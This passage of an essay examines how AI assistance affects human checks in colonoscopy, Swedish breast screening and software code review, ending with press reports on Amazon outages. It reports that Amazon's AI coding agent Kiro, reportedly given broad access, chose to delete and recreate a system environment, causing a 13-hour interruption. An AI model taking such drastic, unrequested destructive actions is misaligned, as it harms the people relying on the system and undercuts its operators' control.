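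A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies that reveal at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die of it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the lining. The rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas a doctor finds, since nobody knows how many were missed. It also depends on the patients. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones.

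Doctors miss 20–26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Some never appear on the screen, perhaps because a fold of the bowel hides them, and others appear but the doctor does not recognise them. AI can help with the second problem. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the four Polish clinics also used. The camera's picture goes to a neural network, which draws a green box around suspicious tissue during the examination. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real growth and whether to remove it.

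This redesign adds a check without removing one, whereas in Swedish breast screening AI replaced a second human reader. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Highly experienced endoscopists seem to gain less. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with such endoscopists, found no added benefit.

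### The drop

The four clinics were taking part in ACCEPT, a trial of AI in bowel-cancer screening. The trial's equipment switched the AI on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the unaided examinations from the three months or so before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived, when the doctors were getting used to it.

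The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. They did 1,443 examinations without AI, all for diagnosis rather than routine screening.

| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences in the patients, Budzyń and colleagues put the odds ratio at 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds of finding an adenoma were therefore about 31% lower than before, while the detection rate itself fell by about a fifth.

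Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI.

The same doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had any AI, in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards, and in 25.3% when they used it. A trial that compared only the two later groups would make AI seem to improve detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse at finding adenomas. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

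In an earlier randomised trial, the same AI system raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%. Their rate with AI was only 25.3%. Exposure to AI may have made them worse even on days when it was on. Another, less alarming possibility is that the patients who came that winter had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the drop on AI-off days was also unrelated to AI.

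The drop was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's drop could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, with unusually high autumn rates returning to normal in winter.

Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate in both periods (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). They found six cancers before and eight after. So there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, though the numbers are too small to rule it out.

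### Objections and replies

Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or the later period. The study compares one autumn with the following winter, and anything else that changed between them could have lowered the rate. Switching the AI on and off by date makes the two later groups more comparable with each other, but it doesn't make the later AI-off group more comparable with the earlier patients. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients in the AI-off group were assigned to it at random. The study reports that the equipment switched on or off automatically for everyone examined on a given day, but doesn't explain how the days were chosen. Budzyń and colleagues accept that their design is vulnerable to such problems and call for randomised trials.

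The later patients included more men (45% against 38%) and more people under sedation. Budzyń and colleagues reply that both differences would normally raise the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. The later patients were also slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), which would lower the rate, but age cannot explain much of the fall. By a rough calculation, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points to lower the detection rate by six points, and adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

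The reason for the examination is a bigger worry. The clinics' records omitted it for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones, so nobody can adjust for it in those patients. Detection can vary greatly with the reason. In a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients returning for surveillance, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms.

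Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised the issue of the doctors' workload in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025). The clinics did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. Tired or hurried doctors might well find fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. If diagnostic examinations replaced screening ones, the doctors may not have been much busier. But patients from a waiting list may differ from those the clinics had been seeing, which strengthens the objection that the two periods aren't comparable. The study has no records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel,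 which would have shown whether they were rushing. Zhou considers this an important gap.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues had deliberately chosen a short period because they expected experienced doctors' skills to change very little on their own in that time. This is a fair defence against the charge that the doctors were declining anyway, but it also gives a reason to doubt that they lost any skill.

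The journal later printed letters about the study. Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed to sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. The detection rate excludes them, and AI does little to help find them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect could be larger for these growths, because spotting them takes more mental effort, but said this needed testing. Kyle Lam was concerned about less experienced doctors, and the three replied that evidence was scarce. They called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said that trials must establish whether the effect is real.

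The fall in detection without AI is probably too large to be due to chance alone, and we would expect such a fall if doctors had come to rely on the AI's green boxes. But a change in which patients were examined could explain much of it.

### Lost skill, lower effort or a different way of looking

If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost skill, so that they would miss adenomas even when trying their hardest. They may instead have made less effort on days when the AI was off, or picked up a different way of looking at the screen.

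Lost skill is the least likely of these, because the doctors kept in practice by doing almost half of their later diagnostic examinations without AI. By contrast, the pilots whom Mengelkoch and colleagues tested in 1971 had not flown at all for four months.

Budzyń and colleagues lean towards lower effort as the explanation. They assume that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. Nobody measured the doctors' motivation, so this is a guess.

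There is some experimental evidence that AI changes how people look for polyps. Troya and colleagues found that people's gaze travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that doctors wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching systematically. But the experiment measured this effect while the AI was running, so it doesn't show whether the habit lasts after the AI is switched off.

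van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title as the study, offer a kinder interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to watch each frame may spend more attention on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or on deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. It is a reasonable idea, but any extra care of this kind in Poland was not enough to keep the AI-off detection rate up.

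To tell the explanations apart, researchers could randomly assign doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for several months. The doctors without AI would show what the season, the workload and the mix of patients do on their own. All the doctors would be tested before, during and after on recorded examinations containing known adenomas, which would work like seeded errors and give a true catch rate. On some tests, the researchers would warn the doctors that no AI was running and that their scores counted. The explanations predict roughly the following:

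| Explanation | Result when warned | Eye movements | After the AI is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Still poor | Eyes reach the adenoma, but the doctor doesn't recognise it | Slow recovery, with practice |
| Lower effort | Back to normal | Search is careless until the warning | Quick recovery |
| Different way of looking | Better, but not fully recovered | Eyes cover less of the screen even after the warning | Recovery as the old habit returns |

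Recordings leave out the work of steering the camera, so the researchers would also need live examinations, ideally with a second doctor re-examining some patients straight afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues propose a randomised crossover trial, in which the same doctors work under both conditions in random order. This trial would settle whether the drop is real, but without the warnings and eye tracking it might not show the cause.

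### Studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than an adenoma, because an adenoma needs a laboratory result to confirm it.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
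|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate was significantly lower after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors' rate appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3%, but some doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last phase, and the increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

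Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, which is more consistent with reduced effort or a change in how doctors look at the screen than with lost skill. But the Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, equivalent to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may have paid little attention to its boxes, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on them. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, so about 17 months of extra experience between the first and last phases could hide a loss.

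The Japanese evidence is harder to reconcile with a temporary effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a clinic that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also moved between working with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% improved in the rooms without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one clinic and that developers of the AI were on the research team. The editorial also mistakenly says that the Polish drop was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

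Henry and East also noticed that, in the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. They wonder whether the AI's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too big for AI to make much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that nobody measured. If so, those differences could also have affected their finding that unaided detection held up.

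### Doctors who learn with AI

Experienced doctors learned to find adenomas before AI arrived, but newcomers who train with it may never learn to find them unaided, a risk called never-skilling. The small amount of evidence on this is encouraging. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided examinations that each did after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, and Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look carefully.

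Although the study includes 6,000 patients, it compares only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. One especially careful doctor in a group of three could account for much of the gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials and concludes that AI helps trainees and less-experienced doctors while they are using it. It identifies their unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

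### Whether unaided detection still matters

A clinic that always uses AI still has reason to care how its doctors perform without it. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, told the Science Media Centre that cyber-attacks or failed IT systems could suddenly take the AI away. The Polish figures suggest a second reason, because detection with AI was no better than it had been before the AI arrived. A higher detection rate with AI may also protect patients less than the same rate achieved by careful searching. Many of the extra finds are tiny adenomas, and Henry and East warn that these could weaken the link between a doctor's detection rate and the cancers the doctor prevents. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

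A clinic that never switches its AI off could not notice a decline like the one in Poland. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. This takes little extra effort in colonoscopy, where the doctor does the whole examination anyway and the AI only adds boxes to the picture. Giving up the AI is also easy. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and stopped using it.

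## Breast screening in Sweden: AI in place of a second reader

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each one. Unlike the Polish colonoscopy clinics, a trial in southern Sweden used AI to remove a human check. For more than nine women in ten, it did without the second radiologist. The radiologists found more cancers this way than when working in pairs.

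### Why two radiologists read each scan

In the half of the trial that kept the usual system, radiologists found about five cancers per 1,000 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assume in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that pace, a radiologist would find about one cancer every four hours. A cancer is easy to miss among so many normal scans, and a second reading makes this less likely. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. European guidelines recommend double reading, but it doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

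Radiologists can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most women they recall do not have cancer. These false alarms cause worry and use up appointments, so a screening method has to be judged on them as well as on the cancers it finds.

### How the AI score set the number of readers

The trial, MASAI, ran at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer assigned each woman at random to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group, and their figures show how sharply the score separated the scans:

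| AI score | Radiologists | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were instructed to switch on the marks only after reading the scan.

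The radiologists also made every recall decision. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they were not simply obeying the software when it flagged a high risk. The figure doesn't show how they responded when the software gave a low score to a woman who had cancer.

### What the trial found

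The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The counts of false alarms and readings come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
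|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The number of readings was 44% lower in both the interim results and the full trial. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim reduction alone saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time.

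The trial's main safety measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. When a radiologist wrongly clears a scan, the cancer may not be discovered until months later, when the woman finds a lump. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives estimates that 20–30% of them could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. A count of cancers found at screening doesn't include these misses, and it can rise because the method picks up slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone.

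The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI method would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. The trial is therefore good evidence that replacing most second readings did not make screening much less safe. It is weaker evidence that AI prevents interval cancers, so ecancer's statement that AI "reduces" them by 12% is too confident.

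Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers, including the interval ones, that radiologists found at screening. The improvement was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation, because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The two groups were randomly assigned and nearly equal in size, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, most of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never.

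Finding more cancers a screening round early could save lives, but some may be harmless and treated needlessly. Hernström and colleagues report two encouraging findings: most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade "in situ" cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The next screening round should help to show whether the extra cancers were worth finding, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find.

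### Two checks that share their mistakes

The benefits office's two checkers each missed 20% of errors. The table applies the same rate to 100 women with cancer, first with independent checks and then with checks that tend to miss the same cancers.

| | Independent checks | Linked checks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first check | 20 | 20 |
| Of those 20, also missed by the second | 4 | 10 |
| Of the other 80, missed by the second | 16 | 10 |
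| Total missed by the second check | 20 | 20 |
| **Missed by both** | **4** | **10** |

The linked second check misses half of the cancers that the first check missed, so 10% of all cancers get through instead of 4%. Each check misses 20% of cancers in both columns, so a manager who looked only at their separate error rates would see no difference.

Two readers can miss the same cancer because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. In Danish data from *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, first readers caught 63.7% of the cancers diagnosed within 24 months. If second readers had been equally good and fully independent, the pairs could have caught about 87%, but they caught 73.9%. Some of the cancers were presumably invisible at screening, and the radiologists who settled disagreements may have dismissed others.

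Checks can also be linked because one influences the other, so a radiologist who sees the AI's marks is not an independent check on it. A mark in the right place helps, but if the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the radiologist is more likely to miss it too, because the lack of a mark suggests that there is nothing to find. Reading the scan before switching on the marks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the MASAI radiologists already knew the AI's score. A wrongly low score therefore cancelled the second reading and also led the remaining radiologist to expect a normal scan.

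Lång and colleagues chose this design to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they expect few cancers and look harder when they expect many. This works as long as the scores are mostly right. Readings were not fully independent under the previous arrangement either, because second readers in that part of Sweden could see the first reader's decision.

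Researchers in Stockholm kept the AI separate from the radiologists' reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading, and scans above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them. AuntMinnie reported that one radiologist plus AI did as well as two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues note that two similar studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4–5% more cancers than ordinary double reading, compared with 29% more in MASAI. The studies used different software, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, radiologists can't learn from AI marks they can't see, and the benefit of showing them the marks in MASAI may have outweighed the loss of independence.

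### When the AI is wrong

Experimenters can test automation bias directly by giving radiologists bad advice. In the best-known example, which *Augmentation or erosion?* covers, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test, which is a high share, and choosing a category is a different task from finding a cancer.

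Newer experiments also found that beginners are the most easily misled, but they found experts less affected than earlier experiments did. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. Inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false alarm on the same scans. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 normal both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on breast images. Misleading advice nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while the accuracy of those who had completed a placement in breast imaging held steady. However, the early-stage trainees were weak to start with, putting only 44% of malignant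 cases in the right category even with correct advice.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists missed more cancers with AI than without it, even though each had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. They read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first alone and then six weeks later with a real AI system. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found. Their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

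However, the share of healthy women the radiologists correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. The unusually high number of cancers seems to have made them more suspicious than normal, and the AI, which was set up for ordinary screening, seems to have reduced that effect. In a real programme, where nearly everyone is healthy, the trade-off might be worthwhile. Some of the 39 losses may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since a radiologist who reads the same scan twice won't always reach the same verdict. The result is compatible with MASAI, where the marks stayed hidden until the end and sensitivity rose, but it suggests that details such as the order of reading could matter a good deal when clinics copy the method.

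### What the trial could not show

MASAI did not test how reading with AI every day for years affects radiologists. The trial's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so they read without AI in about half their sessions throughout the 20 months. Radiologists at a clinic that adopts AI for everyone lose this regular practice at reading without it.

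Alternating between reading with and without AI does not seem to have weakened radiologists' unaided reading. In the group without AI, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the programme's rate before the trial. But nobody tested individual radiologists, and regular practice without AI may have protected their skills. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could lead to over-reliance and more harmful automation bias over time. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) also lists among the trial's limitations the possibility that AI's influence on screening will change.

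The trial provides even less evidence about newcomers. Of the 16 radiologists, 15 had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and only they could read scans alone. Lång and colleagues expect that clinics will have to revise this rule. If a clinic kept it, trainees would read only the scans that scored 10, which made up 7% of the total. They would see plenty of cancers but get little practice at clearing normal scans, and the Al-Bazzaz experiment suggests that seeing a high proportion of cancers makes people raise more false alarms. If the clinic dropped the rule, beginners would read most scans with no colleague to catch their mistakes, and wrong AI advice misleads beginners most. A good teaching collection of old mammograms with known outcomes might solve much of this, but the trial did not test one.

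MASAI also didn't test the effect of software updates, since it used one version of Transpara and one make of X-ray machine. The designers expected about 10% of scans to score 10, but only 7.2% did. An update that moved the scores slightly could change how many women get a second reader without anyone deciding to change it. The researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms and run new versions on them. This is a sensible way to check whether an update misses known cancers, but it cannot show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

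The trial also did not test the fallback under strain. The software failed to analyse 342 scans, and two radiologists read each of them in the usual way. This was easy because half the women in the trial were getting double reading anyway. A clinic that had cut its staff to match the new workload would have to do about 79% more readings if the software stopped working. Mammograms can wait a few days, but a long failure would create a backlog that the remaining radiologists could not clear.

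### Adoption and monitoring

Sweden's regions run its health services and make their own decisions about AI. Region Skåne (2024), where the trial took place, published a formal assessment of AI in breast screening. Sjödin (2025), in *AI-stöd vid Mammografi*, lists Skåne and five other regions as planning to introduce it, and reports that a Stockholm hospital, Capio St. Göran, did so in 2023. Some of these decisions therefore came before the results on interval cancers. After those results were published, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported that many regions had started using AI and that more would probably follow.

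Denmark's Capital Region has also introduced AI, as Vejborg (2026) describes in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*. Norway's health directorate is more tentative and recommends developing AI within the existing programme, according to FHI (2026). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines the everyday use of AI across Germany, where two radiologists must read each scan independently.

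England is running a larger trial first. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Xinhua journalist 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that at least one radiologist will still read every scan, and that the health service will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the current system. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

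Lång told ecancer that clinics should introduce AI cautiously and monitor it continuously. The trial is a partial model for this monitoring. Its researchers watched for a fall in the recall rate, which could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers, and they could have stopped the trial if the detection rate had dropped to 3 per 1,000. Any clinic can track both rates within months, but neither shows how many cancers radiologists miss.

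Interval cancers reveal misses, but slowly and in small numbers. At the trial's rate, a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 31 interval cancers, and chance alone could move that figure anywhere from about 20 to 42. A real increase of a fifth could therefore go unnoticed for years. Having a second radiologist read a random sample of low-scoring scans wouldn't help much either, since the trial's radiologists found only one cancer in about 5,000 such scans. A clinic would learn more from seeded errors, which are old mammograms with known cancers and falsely low scores mixed into the scans that one radiologist reads alone.

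## Software teams: AI writes the code and people review it

Software companies shipped faulty code long before AI could write any, and most coped well enough. A programming mistake is usually easier to undo than a missed cancer, and companies check code in several ways before it reaches customers. AI has now made code quick to write, but reading it carefully still takes a person about as long as before.

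### How software companies live with faulty code

Suppose a programmer at an online shop changes how the website calculates postage. The programmer submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the company's shared code. Automated tests run the new code on orders with known answers, such as a 2 kg parcel to Norway. Code review comes next: a colleague reads the change and either approves it or sends it back with comments. After approval, the programmer merges the change into the shared code, and the company might release it to 1% of customers before everyone else. If orders start to fail, engineers revert the change by restoring the earlier version.

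The tests catch only mistakes that somebody thought to test for. A reviewer can notice others, such as the new rule treating an island as if a van could drive there. The staged release limits the damage from mistakes that get past both, provided they show up quickly. Overcharging one customer in 500 by 2% might go unnoticed for months. Restoring the old code also won't bring back records that a mistake has deleted.

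*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a way of passing on knowledge as well as finding defects. Newcomers learn from comments on their own code, and reviewers get to know parts of the system they didn't write, which helps when one of those parts breaks.

AI makes reviewing a larger share of the work of changing code. If a change takes six hours to write and half an hour to review, reviewing is about 8% of the work. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour of giving instructions, reviewing becomes half of the work. A company that doesn't want its programmers to spend half their day reading code has to accept fewer changes, review them less carefully or have AI do some of the reviewing.

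### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues studied an unnamed mid-sized software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. With access to the company's internal records, the researchers examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

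The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The study compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Its main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times the earlier level. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also had unusually favourable conditions for AI, with no limits on spending on the tools and a lot of new code.

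Total output grew even more, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing code grew to only 1.5 times its level then. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes. The table shows rough estimates calculated from the study's percentages, with the company's early-2025 output set at 100 changes.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
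| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |
| **All changes** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewers made up for much of this, covering 84% of changes by the end of the period, up from about 19%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

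The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while roughly doubling the number of silent approvals. A silent approval does not prove that the reviewer skimmed, since a small, correct change may need no comment, but there is no obvious reason why twice as many changes should suddenly have needed none. However, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny.

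The quality figures look reassuring. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

It is much weaker evidence that the checks still work. The share of reverts can hold steady while their number rises, and He and colleagues estimate that AI use increased reverts per developer to about 1.4 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Engineers also revert a change only after someone has noticed the fault and decided not to repair it instead. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Like the benefits office with its 40 corrections, the company can't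 tell from its records how many errors there were to find.

Whether a team has built up safety debt depends largely on how good its AI reviewers are. There is little public evidence on this, but *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives one useful figure. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all got past Anthropic's existing checks, so it is clearly worth having an AI read every change in addition to a person. But if the AI replaced the person, it would still miss the other two-thirds and might also miss bugs that the person used to catch.

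The figure may be too favourable for AI-written code. Anthropic describes the old bugs as its engineers' mistakes, so Claude was mostly reviewing code written by people. When Claude reviews its own code, the same misunderstanding may affect both the code and the review, as with the linked checks in breast screening.

### Amazon's outages

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI had contributed to outages at Amazon, and Amazon denied most of the report. The two had argued about an earlier incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power to other companies.

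The earlier incident was a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with it told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that outages of this kind were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention.

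Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error, not AI error". It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions), and that this could have happened with any tool or with none. The interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI. Amazon called the claim that this second incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

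The distinction between user error and AI error is not very helpful here. If the Financial Times's sources are right, somebody gave an agent too much access and the agent then made a drastic choice, so both contributed. Amazon's remedy is more informative than its choice of words. Among other safeguards, it added a human check by requiring peer review for access to production systems, which are the ones customers use.

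The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping website, which had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During the worst, which lasted six hours, customers could not check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that more than 22,000 users reported problems to an outage tracker, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time.

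Amazon then held a meeting to discuss the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for it that the Financial Times had seen. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected a lot at once. Amazon published its own account a few days later. The two versions differ as follows:

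| | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the factors in a trend going back months | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
| AI-written code | Not specified | None of the incidents involved it |
| New sign-off rule | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | No such rule |
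| Purpose of the meeting | A "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |

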